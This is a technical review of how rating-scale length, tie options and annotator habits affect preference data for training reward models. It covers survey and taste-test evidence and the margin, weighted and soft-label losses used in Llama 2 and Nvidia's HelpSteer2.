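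The analysis may have put the slider at a disadvantage. To calculate its scores, the researchers used only the judgements between images that were adjacent in the ranking, and ignored the sizes of all the other differences observers had reported. They did this because an observer's difference between A and B, plus their difference between B and C, seldom equalled the difference they gave between A and C.

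That inconsistency is a problem for training a reward model on preference strength. The model's reward differences always add up, so if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, A must score 2 above C. If the loss treats annotators' strength ratings as exact distances, the model therefore often can't match them all. The directions of preferences can also conflict, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but they constrain the scores much less than exact distances do.

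Adding points to a scale can reduce its sensitivity, depending on which points are added. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997) had three radiologists judge 140 pairs of chest images twice, once on a five-category scale and once by forced choice. One image in each pair had lost detail through heavy compression. The radiologists picked the uncompressed image 66.8% of the time when they had to choose, but 88.5% of their answers on the five-category scale were "comparable", the middle category. The presence of that category probably explains most of the result, rather than the number of categories.

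### How annotators use the same scale differently

People can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one expert gave a 1 or a 5 on the five-point scale in 10% of ratings, while another did so in 81%. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. They varied less when they compared paintings in pairs, where the share of answers favouring the first painting ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, but the form for comparing pairs had only three buttons, which also gave them fewer ways to differ.

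Belz and Kow's picture descriptions show how much these habits can matter. Eight raters scored the fluency of descriptions from eight sources, each a program or a group of people, on a seven-point scale. The equal numbers of raters and sources make their influences easy to compare. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, differences between raters accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores, and differences between sources for about 10%.

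The same thing can happen to strength labels even when annotators have identical preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben use Nvidia's six answers and feel the same difference between the two responses in each of four pairs. Ana chooses "slightly better" for differences below 0.5, "better" from 0.5, and "much better" from 1.2. Ben's cut-offs are 1.5 and 3.0.

| Pair | Felt difference (positive favours A) | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
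|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | A slightly better | A slightly better |
| 2 | −0.9 | B better | B slightly better |
| 3 | +1.6 | A much better | A better |
| 4 | −2.5 | B much better | B better |

Ana and Ben agree on the direction of all four pairs but on the strength of only one. After binarisation, their labels would be identical. If a developer kept the strengths and had Ana and Ben each label half of a dataset, a reward model could learn that the responses in Ana's half differ more in quality, just because she says "much better" more readily than Ben.

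Mantiuk and colleagues tried to correct for such habits by dividing each observer's slider answers by their standard deviation. With Nvidia's numbers for the labels, this works for pairs 3 and 4, where Ana's 3 and Ben's 2 both become about 1.26. But on pair 1, where they pressed the same button, Ana's answer becomes 0.42 and Ben's 0.63, and on pair 2 their answers become 0.84 and 0.63. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all of a person's answers by the same factor, so it can't correct for Ana and Ben placing their cut-offs in different proportions. A developer could estimate each person's cut-offs separately, but that takes many answers from each of them.

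These habits can affect the ratings more when the scale has more points. On a two-button form without ties, Ana and Ben will give different answers only if they feel differently about the responses or one of them makes a mistake. A four-point scale has one cut-off on each side that they can place differently, a six-point scale has two, and an eight-point scale has three.

### Scale feedback in robot learning

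Robotics researchers have also tried replacing a simple choice with a position on a scale, an approach usually called scale feedback. The task resembles RLHF for language models, except that the person compares two short clips of a robot's movement. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) builds on an earlier method that allowed only three answers, stored as 1 for left, 0 for right and 0.5 for equal. Cao, Wong and Lin allow any value from 0 to 1, so someone who mildly prefers the left clip might answer 0.7, and they use that number as a soft label in the Bradley–Terry loss.

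In simulations of walking and running robots, Cao and colleagues report higher rewards with graded answers than with the three fixed ones. In the method they describe, the answers come from a program with access to each clip's true reward, not from people. The program avoids most of the problems that limit long scales, such as fatigue, shifting cut-offs and mistakes about which clip is better, so the result may not hold for human raters.

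The program's numbers don't measure strength of preference either, because it calculates them from the better clip's reward alone. It converts that reward to a value between 0 and 1, according to where it falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the clips' rewards. If the left clip is better, the answer is 0.5 plus half of that value. If those percentiles are 0 and 100, for example, the answer is 0.95, close to complete certainty, when the left clip is worth 90 and the right 89, but only 0.70 when the left is worth 40 and the right 5.

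The much larger gap therefore produces the weaker preference. The robots may have learned faster because the labels showed how good the winning clip was in absolute terms, which an ordinary comparison doesn't show. A person who uses a slider to rate how much better one clip is would give different information.

### Tests with language-model responses

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compares three formats for annotating pairs of language model responses. The researchers randomly divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group used a two-way choice, one a five-point scale, and one a new format based on fuzzy sets, which allow an item to belong partly to a category. Each group labelled the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, and annotators repeated 10% of their work after a week.

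Consistency between the two rounds was 0.73 for the two-way choice and 0.76 for the five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was also higher on the five-point scale, by about 7% when calculated from the new format's reported advantage over each of the others. Both differences are in the same direction as in the survey research, but each group had only five people, so a couple of unusually careful annotators could easily produce gaps this small.

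The reported speeds give another reason for caution. Annotators using the new format took 15.7% less time than those who only chose a response, whereas Mantiuk and colleagues' observers took longer to make a graded comparison than a simple choice. The new format may be easier to use, or the faster annotators may have happened to be in that group. If so, differences between the annotators could also explain the differences in consistency.

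Some researchers have varied the number of scale points for AI judges, which are language models that evaluate text in place of people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a score of 0.263 with a five-point scale and 0.254 with a seven-point scale on a set of health questions. The system averages the numbers on the scale, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. It can therefore produce a rating such as 3.6 even on the five-point scale, so extra points add little. A person selects only one point, so a human rating doesn't record the rater's uncertainty in this way.

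In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), an AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of −0.07 on a three-point scale, 0.22 on a five-point scale and 0.01 on a seven-point scale. Chance or a quirk of the prompt seems more likely than a real advantage for five points, since there is no obvious reason why a judge would be somewhat useful with five points and useless with three or seven.

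### How far results on single items apply to pairs

A short scale probably loses less information when people compare two responses than it does in survey experiments where people rate items one at a time. A diner who can only rate restaurants "very poor" or "very good" will give a decent restaurant and a superb one the same rating. If asked which is better, the same diner will pick the superb one, and two options are enough to record that choice. Two-point ratings have low reliability partly because they lose this kind of information, which comparisons preserve.

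Reliability also means something different in a survey. Preston and Colman's correlations measure whether people who gave high ratings the first time did so again, so consistently generous respondents help to raise them. When someone compares two responses, generosity applies to both and cancels out. A tendency to choose the ends of the scale doesn't cancel out, because it affects how much better the preferred response seems to be. Dropping from eight points to two might therefore reduce reliability less in a preference dataset than it did in the restaurant survey, and some of the lost reliability would have come from raters' habit of choosing the ends of the scale.

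The popular advice to use about seven points is also hard to apply to comparison scales. Preston and Colman connect their results to psychologist George Miller's 1956 proposal that people can distinguish about seven levels of a single quality. A seven-point rating scale has seven levels of quality, but a seven-point comparison scale has only three strengths of preference on each side and a midpoint. It is an open question whether a limit of about seven would apply to the total number of points or to the strengths on each side.

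Other findings should carry over better. Weijters and colleagues found, using a two-sided scale, that extra grades change the strength of answers but not their direction. This fits Mantiuk and colleagues' finding that a slider and a forced choice gave nearly identical rankings. The differences in how people use the ends of a scale should also carry over, since raters using a comparison scale must likewise decide for themselves what each button means. The effect on rating time is less certain to carry over. Reading two long responses takes much longer than looking at two photographs, so a few extra seconds choosing a button would be a smaller share of the total time.

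*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010) argues that people who rate single texts tend to agree poorly with one another and with their own earlier answers. Instead, it has evaluators judge which of two texts is better and how strong their preference is. Because the experiment compares these two tasks, it doesn't show how many levels of preference strength the form should offer.

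A direct test would randomly assign annotators to scales of two, four, six or eight points, each with no tie option and a label on every point, and have them judge the same pairs twice. Starting from the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 71% would require about 3,700 repeated comparisons on each scale, and more if a few annotators made most of them.

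## Experiments on offering a tie or "no preference" option

Adding points to a scale mostly changes how strongly people answer. A tie option can also change how often each response wins, because some people who would have picked a winner choose the tie instead. Survey researchers study this with a split ballot, asking two random halves of a sample the same question but offering a middle answer to only one half. Taste-test researchers use a stricter method, giving people two identical samples and counting how many still claim to prefer one.

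### Survey questions with and without a middle answer

The best-known tests of offering a middle answer are by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. In their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, they reported that offering one usually raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Among everyone else, the balance between the two sides mostly stayed the same. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) also ran six split-ballot tests, reported in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*.

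Davidson's model of ties predicts that adding a middle answer won't change the balance between the two sides, whereas the Rao–Kupper model predicts that the leading side's share will grow slightly. If people split 60–40 on a question with no middle answer, and 20% take the middle when they can, the Rao–Kupper model predicts a 62–38 split among the rest. Detecting that shift reliably would take nearly 10,000 decided answers on each form, far more than most surveys collect. The split-ballot results suggest that a middle answer doesn't distort the balance much, but they can't show which model is right.

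They also don't show which respondents choose the middle option. The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed in 1991 that many survey answers come from satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. A careful respondent has to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. A satisficer skips some of that work, and is more likely to do so when the question is hard or their motivation is low. The middle option attracts satisficers because it is easy to defend. An annotator comparing two long responses on an unfamiliar subject late in a shift has good reason to satisfice.

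Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) note that a midpoint may attract both people with no opinion and people who lean one way but don't want to work out which. When they asked people who had chosen the midpoint what they meant by it, most had no opinion.

In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic report an experiment in the 1992 Euro-Barometer survey, which asked people whether they agreed with statements about science and technology. Offering a middle answer reduced the random error in the responses, making them more reliable, without affecting their validity. This suggests that people don't choose the middle answer mainly as an easy way out, because then offering it should have made the data worse.

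This result is compatible with what Sturgis and colleagues found. People with no opinion still have to answer, and without a middle option they pick a side more or less at random. Offering a middle option improves the data because these people can choose it instead of guessing, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

Opinion surveys are an imperfect guide to annotation because someone with no opinion on nuclear power can't form a good one during an interview, while an annotator who can't separate two responses can usually read them again. In a preference dataset, a tie chosen to save effort may therefore record no preference where a little more reading would have produced one.

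### Preferences between identical samples

In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003), Jeon, Kim and colleagues gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. The main experiments used potato chips and an answer sheet with a "no preference" option.

| Answer sheet | Chose "no preference" | Claimed a preference |
|---|---|---|
| One "no preference" option | About 30% | About 70% |
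| Two or three such options | Up to about 60% | As few as about 40% |

Most people claimed to prefer one of two identical samples even though they could choose "no preference". Some of those preferences may have been honest, since chips from the same bag vary in crispness, for example. But that can't explain why adding more "no preference" options roughly doubled the number of people who chose one. People seem to have inferred from the options what sort of answer to expect, since a form with two options for a preference and one for none implies that most people will have a preference.

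In the Rao–Kupper model, the cut-offs moved from about ±0.62 to about ±1.39, although the chips hadn't changed. A developer therefore can't assume that annotators' cut-offs stay the same from one form to another. The shift also makes answers less informative when two responses are equally good. With a 30% tie rate, each answer is about 18% more informative than on a form without ties, but with a 60% tie rate it is only 2% more informative. Arena's voting form has two options that don't pick a winner, "tie" and "both are bad", and offering the second may itself increase the number of votes without a winner.

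Whether the single "no preference" option came first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference to how often people chose it. This is weak evidence against satisficing (settling for the first acceptable answer) as the main reason for choosing it, because people who satisfice should choose it more often when it comes first.

Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than American consumers. When Jeon and colleagues instead asked people to rate how much they liked each sample and inferred the preference from the two ratings, "no preference" became more common in both countries but remained less common among Koreans. Annotators from different countries could therefore produce different tie rates for the same pair of responses.

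Other taste researchers report that people are even more reluctant to choose "no preference". *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, a 2015 summary from the sensory-testing company Compusense, describes published results in which relatively few consumers chose it, even when the two samples were identical.

#### Using identical pairs as a baseline

When people compare two identical chips, 35% might choose the first sample, 35% the second, and 30% "no preference". A company should then compare the results for its real products with those figures instead of with 100% ties. Taste researchers call this baseline an identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no preference option* explains that the norm can differ between product categories and can reveal divided tastes.

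Suppose a new recipe and an old one get 45% each, with 10% of people expressing no preference. A forced choice would give 50–50, as it would for identical chips. With the tie option, the low rate of "no preference" shows that people notice a difference but disagree about which recipe is better. For AI responses, the same comparison could, without needing several annotators per pair, distinguish a pair that nobody can tell apart from one that splits annotators, like the long and short answers about necklaces in MultiPref.

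The same paper shows that one proposed test gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. By a rough calculation, if the norm comes from only as many people as the test itself, a chi-squared test that treats the norm as exact will show a difference between identical products about 22% of the time instead of 5%.

*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a second use for identical pairs, or "placebos", which is to identify people who avoid "no preference" and remove their answers. At the rates Jeon and colleagues found, filtering on a single placebo pair would remove about 70% of the panel, so a developer would need several placebos per person to identify those who avoid "no preference" most often.

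Placebos are also harder to make from text than from potato chips, because annotators would notice at once that two responses were identical. A developer could use close paraphrases, but some preferences between them would be real.

#### What fills the gap

People who have to choose between equal things don't necessarily choose at random. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason, and they gave reasons about the stockings instead.

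A stated reason for a forced choice is weak evidence of a preference, because a person who chose an answer by its position can still give a sensible one. This limits the value of asking annotators to justify their answers, which some developers do as a quality check.

Wu found something similar with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of responses and had to pick the better one. Four times per person, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One person, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

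These participants may have had real preferences and still missed the swap, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed a tie button. The second page showed only one response, with no A or B label, so participants had to remember the chosen text well enough to recognise the wrong one, and people can forget the wording of a response they preferred. People in earlier versions of the experiment also failed to notice when researchers swapped photographs of faces they had chosen. A better sign of weak preferences is that Wu's participants agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's public data only 56.1% of the time, although the original workers had felt more than the weakest preference for those responses.

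### How wording and training change the labels

Annotators can choose a tie instead of guessing only if they know they would be guessing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that people also give confident answers that depend on how the researchers set up the task.

In their driving game, people can reasonably compare clips by how many points a vehicle collects or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. The second rule can favour a vehicle that has collected fewer points but is heading the right way. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to influence, then calculated how many answers matched the intended rule.

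| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Match in the control group | Match in the influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant numbers beside each clip | Points collected | 49% | 75% |
| | Quality of moves | 56% | 76% |
| Trained people to apply the rule | Points collected | 54% | 76% |
| | Quality of moves | 69% | 75% |
| Changed only the question | Points collected | 55% | 65% |
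| | Quality of moves | 70% | 69% |

The first two changes had large effects. But after the training, the researchers asked people which path had the highest "score so far", or the highest possible final score, instead of which path they preferred, so the answers partly show that people can follow instructions. Training people in one game and testing them in another raised the match with the points rule from 60% to about 86%, but didn't raise the match with the other rule.

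The third change, to the wording of the question, is closest to what a developer might do by accident. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" changed the match by ten percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging the clips that way.

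These figures come from small, carefully selected groups. In the wording experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, which left nine in each group. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group that learned to judge the quality of moves, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

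Everyone could also answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded those answers, and in their main paired tests they dropped a pair from every group if anyone had answered it that way. This removed few answers:

| Experiment | Group | "Can't tell" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Control | 27 of 500 |
| | Points collected | 3 of 500 |
| | Quality of moves | 9 of 500 |
| Wording | Control | 16 of 450 |
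| | Points collected | 13 of 450 |
| | Quality of moves | 8 of 450 |

Training may have made people more willing to choose, since a clear rule settles many doubtful cases. But with ten people in each group, one hesitant person could account for most of the 27. Every form included "can't tell", so the experiment can't show what those people would have done if forced to choose.

The new question about immediate outcomes shifted about a tenth of the answers, but only about 3% were "can't tell", so most people whose answers depended on the wording must have felt able to choose. If the same is true when people compare AI responses, offering a tie option won't prevent a badly worded question from distorting the data.

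### The case for forcing a choice

Designers who leave out the tie button, as Nvidia's did, hope to detect weak preferences and to stop annotators from avoiding the effort of choosing. The evidence for the first benefit is fairly good, at least when people would otherwise overuse the middle answer. In a study by Gur and colleagues, radiologists called most image pairs "comparable" when they could, but picked the uncompressed image about two times in three when they had to choose. If the Rao–Kupper model holds, each answer on the form with the middle category gave less than half as much information about the difference between the images as a forced choice did (0.10 against 0.22).

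*GenArena* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI model that judges pairs of generated images. When the judge could answer "tie", it did so for nearly 40% of the pairs where people had picked a clear winner. Without that option, it agreed with people on 83.9% of those pairs, a gain of 29 percentage points.

The answers gained by forcing a choice on tied pairs seem to be less reliable than the others. With a tie option, the judge picked a winner on a little over 60% of all pairs and agreed with people on about 55% of all pairs, so roughly nine in ten of the winners it picked were right. If it picked the same winners under forced choice, it was right on only about three in four of the pairs it had called ties. That is still much better than guessing, but a dataset that records both kinds of answer as plain wins doesn't show which ones are less reliable.

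The test also favours forced choice by design, because it includes only pairs for which people had picked a winner. A judge that must choose would be wrong on every pair that people called a tie.

Direct comparison can sometimes recover weak preferences even when ties are allowed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score responses separately from 0 to 100, then compare the same responses in pairs with "tie" as an allowed answer. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, and the direct comparison tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, one response was better by the study's reference standard, and GPT-5 picked that response in 78.5% of them when comparing the two directly.

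The two AI judges used the tie option at very different rates, so how one model uses ties is weak evidence of how another model would, and even weaker evidence of how people would.

*SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a model that isolates sounds in recordings, reports that human annotators agreed more when they rated two outputs side by side and also answered a tie-breaking question about which they preferred. The tie-breaker widened the gap between the two ratings by about 0.15 points on average. The researchers see this as greater sensitivity to small differences, but it could also mean that raters adjusted their scores to fit the preference they had just been asked for. The procedure took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a simple comparison.

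There is much less support for using forced choice to make annotators work harder. Without a tie option, an annotator who doesn't want to read two long responses can still satisfice by pressing the first button or choosing the response that looks longer. In the Euro-Barometer experiment, answers contained more random error without the middle option. Error should have fallen if forced choice had made people think harder.

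Developers can also detect lazy ties more easily than lazy choices. An annotator who marks 60% of pairs as ties when colleagues mark 25% stands out immediately, but if that annotator guessed instead, the labels would look ordinary and the developer would need repeated or placebo pairs to notice.

### The case for a tie option

The main argument for a tie option is that it keeps guesses out of the data. Votes on public arenas suggest that people use ties for close calls. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate rose to 21.1% among the most evenly matched pairs, and across all the pairs, ties became rarer as the gap between the two models grew (correlation −0.575). Voters who pressed "tie" merely to save effort would not have produced this correlation. Tang and colleagues found that tie rates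 varied much less with the gap, but their draws probably included "both bad" votes, and there is no obvious reason to expect more of those between evenly matched models.

In the potato-chip experiments, 70% of people claimed a preference between identical samples even when they were offered one "no preference" option. If annotators behaved the same way, adding a tie button and discarding the ties would remove only 30% of the labels on pairs with no real difference, and the remaining labels on those pairs would still be guesses.

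The harm those labels do depends on what people base them on. Random choices between equally good responses do little harm, because they cancel out over many pairs. Position bias also largely cancels out if the developer randomises the order, because the reward model never sees which response came first. The bias still adds noise and makes real differences look smaller, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer a particular kind of response.

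Guesses based on length or formatting are worse, because the reward model can detect those features in the text. If hesitant annotators tend to choose the longer response, the model can learn to reward length. Nvidia's instruction to pick the shorter response in a real tie can teach it to reward brevity instead. Anthropic's instruction to press one of the two middle buttons avoided this problem because the researchers later discarded those answers.

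Wu's experiments show that wrong labels on close pairs can harm a reward model. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's public data before training. The smaller of two reward models changed its preferred response on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest differences in score, and on 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest differences. This exaggerates the effect of guessing, because Wu reversed every label on the chosen pairs, whereas people who guess on close pairs get about half of them right.

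Even random labels may not have a neutral effect on a reward model. When Wu randomized every label in the dataset, the correlation between the model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The two figures come from different correlation measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A few random labels among many good ones should have a much smaller effect.

#### Whether a guess is a weak preference

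Both arguments depend on what an unstable answer means. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak preferences from non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers with no opinion behind them. In one dataset, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and the same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It seems unlikely that the person's opinion of a greeting changed that much.

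The example comes from ratings, which are more affected by a rater's harsh or generous mood than comparisons are. The researchers also chose their 44 repeated cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so their finding that 57% were non-attitudes applies only to inconsistent answers and doesn't measure how common such answers are.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some unstable answers are useful. They write that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. Forced choice works well in this case because, over many similar pairs, the labels will favour A three times out of four, while a tie button would hide some of that lean. The same labels would be misleading if the person chose A because of the question's wording or A's place on the screen.

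A single answer can't distinguish these cases on either kind of form. A second question could at least keep doubtful answers separate, by having annotators who mark a tie say which response they would choose if they had to. The developer would then record which way the annotator leaned and know that the preference was weak. This would take a little more time on each tied pair, and annotators in a hurry might learn to avoid the tie button to skip the extra question.

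## Reward models trained on strength of preference

Information about how strong a preference is helps a reward model only if training uses it. The standard loss ignores strength, so developers have to change it. They have tried requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong, giving strong preferences more weight, replacing the label that names a winner with a probability that one response is better, and learning the cut-offs between points on the rating scale along with the scores.

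### Four losses for one pair

In the earlier example, the two kettle explanations have scores of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. If the annotator answers "A is better", the middle of three strengths, the standard loss for the pair is still 0.31, and its slope, which measures how strongly the label pushes the two scores apart, is still 0.27.

A margin *m* is an amount by which the loss asks the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's:

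$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

If the margins for the three strengths of preference are 1, 2 and 3, the kettle pair gets a margin of 2. Response A scores 1 above B, so subtracting the margin leaves −1, and the loss is −log σ(−1), or 1.31. The loss would be the same with no margin if A scored 1 below B. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference rises to 0.73. Developers can also calculate the margin from separate ratings of the two responses. In Lambert's example, the preferred response is rated 5 and the other is rated 2, so the margin is 3.

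A weight *w* multiplies the whole loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

With a weight of 2, the loss is 0.63 and the push is 0.54, much as if the training data contained the pair twice.

A soft label *p* treats the annotator's answer as a probability that the chosen response is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_c - r_r) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_r - r_c)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* traces this method to Apple's language models and gives example values of 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.85 for "better" and 0.95 for the strongest preference. With a value of 0.85, the kettle pair has a loss of 0.46 and a push of only 0.12, because the model already predicts a probability of 0.73. The push reaches zero at a reward difference of 1.73, where the prediction is 0.85.

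Ordinal regression uses the ordered logit model. Suppose the cut-offs on A's side are currently 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with matching ones on B's side. "Better" then means that the felt difference lay between 1.5 and 2.5, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left[\sigma(d - 1.5) - \sigma(d - 2.5)\right]$$

With *d* = 1, the model gives the answer "better" a probability of 0.195, so the loss is 1.63 and the push is 0.44. Training would also lower the cut-off at 1.5 and raise the one at 2.5, making "better" more likely.

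The table shows the push for each strength, with negative numbers where the label pulls the scores together.

| Loss | "Slightly better", *d* = 1 | "Better", *d* = 1 | "Much better", *d* = 1 | "Slightly better", *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
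| Ordinal regression | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.82 | −0.74 |

The last column shows the most important difference. If the two responses' scores are already 3 apart and the annotator calls A only slightly better, the soft label and the ordinal loss bring the scores closer together. A margin or a weight still pushes them further apart, but less than it would for a strong preference.

Changing the loss also changes what a reward difference means. If 73% of people choose A and everyone calls their choice "better", the standard and weighted losses are both minimized at a reward difference of 1. With a margin of 2, the minimum is at about 2.6, and with a soft label of 0.85 it is at about 0.7, so neither model's scores predict how people will vote. Soft labels are a particular problem when nearly everyone has the same mild preference. If one response is a copy of the other with a typing error, a soft label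 of 0.75 implies that a quarter of people would prefer the version with the error.

### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,418,091 comparisons, which annotators made in 14 weekly batches. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The form therefore had eight ordered answers, four in each direction, and no tie, although undecided annotators could choose the lowest level.

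Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response that annotators had chosen, on held-out helpfulness pairs for the first model and held-out safety pairs for the second.

| Annotators' rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
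| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily from the top row to the fourth, which shows that the strength labels carry information. If annotators had chosen the strengths at random, the model would have been equally accurate at every level. It did little better than guessing on the weakest pairs, probably because annotators were close to guessing on many of them too. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agreed less with one another when the responses were similar.

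The researchers tested whether the margin helped by training the helpfulness model with no margin, with small margins and with large margins. From the strongest rating to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Annotators' rating | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
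| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins raised overall accuracy by about half a point, with the largest gain on pairs where the preference was clearest. Touvron and colleagues also say that large margins hurt accuracy on similar responses, but the drop was only 0.2 points compared with no margin, or 0.7 compared with small margins. If each weekly batch supplied 1,000 test pairs, an overall accuracy near 63% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the error would be larger for the pairs with the weakest preferences. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than these standard errors imply, but a change of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

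The margin had a clearer effect on the scores themselves, pushing them towards two extremes, one high and one low. Larger margins did so more strongly. This follows from the loss, since a "significantly better" pair with a margin of 3 still has a loss of 0.69 when its scores are 3 apart, the same as a pair with equal scores under the standard loss. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution.

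Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta otherwise kept the Llama 2 training objective, and it filtered out pairs with similar responses. Touvron and colleagues use "similar" for pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure", so Meta probably used the strength ratings to decide which pairs to remove. Anthropic had used its eight-point scale for the same purpose.

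Margins may also have become less useful as the Llama 2 chat models improved, because annotators gave more "negligibly better/unsure" ratings and fewer "significantly better" ones. The margin helped most on the clearest pairs, so its average benefit would shrink as those pairs became rarer.

For some Llama 3 prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, and Meta ranked the edited response first, the chosen response second and the rejected response last. This ranking adds some information about strength of preference without a graded scale, because the edited response must be better than the rejected one by a wider margin than the chosen response is.

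### Weights and margins on Nvidia's data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia's researchers compared a loss with a margin to a weighted loss, which they introduced as "Scaled Bradley–Terry". They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs, after removing those whose final label was zero. Both the margin and the weight were 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

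Accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. A reward model gets a task right if it scores the better of two responses higher. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in four categories.

| Loss | Started from a language model | Started from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The models in the last column started from a reward model that had learned to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings and already scored 93.0. Further training with the standard loss lowered that score slightly, training with the margin left it unchanged, and training with the weight raised it.

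The weight raised the score by 1.2 points over the standard loss in one comparison and by 1.0 in the other. With this many tasks, a single score has a standard error of at least half a point, so either gain alone would be weak evidence. Similar gains from two starting points are more convincing. The effect varied by category. When both models started from a language model, the weight raised the score on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0.

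Nvidia's researchers think the weight probably did better because it uses the strength labels most effectively. They also note that the weight, unlike the margin, doesn't assume a minimum distance between the scores. The margins in their test went up to 3. Touvron and colleagues' small margins were a third of that size and gave the same average gain as their large ones, so a smaller margin might have done better on Nvidia's data.

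Weighting resembles a mild form of dropping weak preferences. A rough calculation from the published distribution of labels suggests that "slightly better" pairs made up 43% of the training data but received 24% of the weight, while "much better" pairs made up 21% and received 35%. A developer could test whether the three levels of strength add anything beyond reducing the influence of weak preferences by comparing a reward model trained with the weighted loss to one trained with the standard loss on only the "better" and "much better" pairs.

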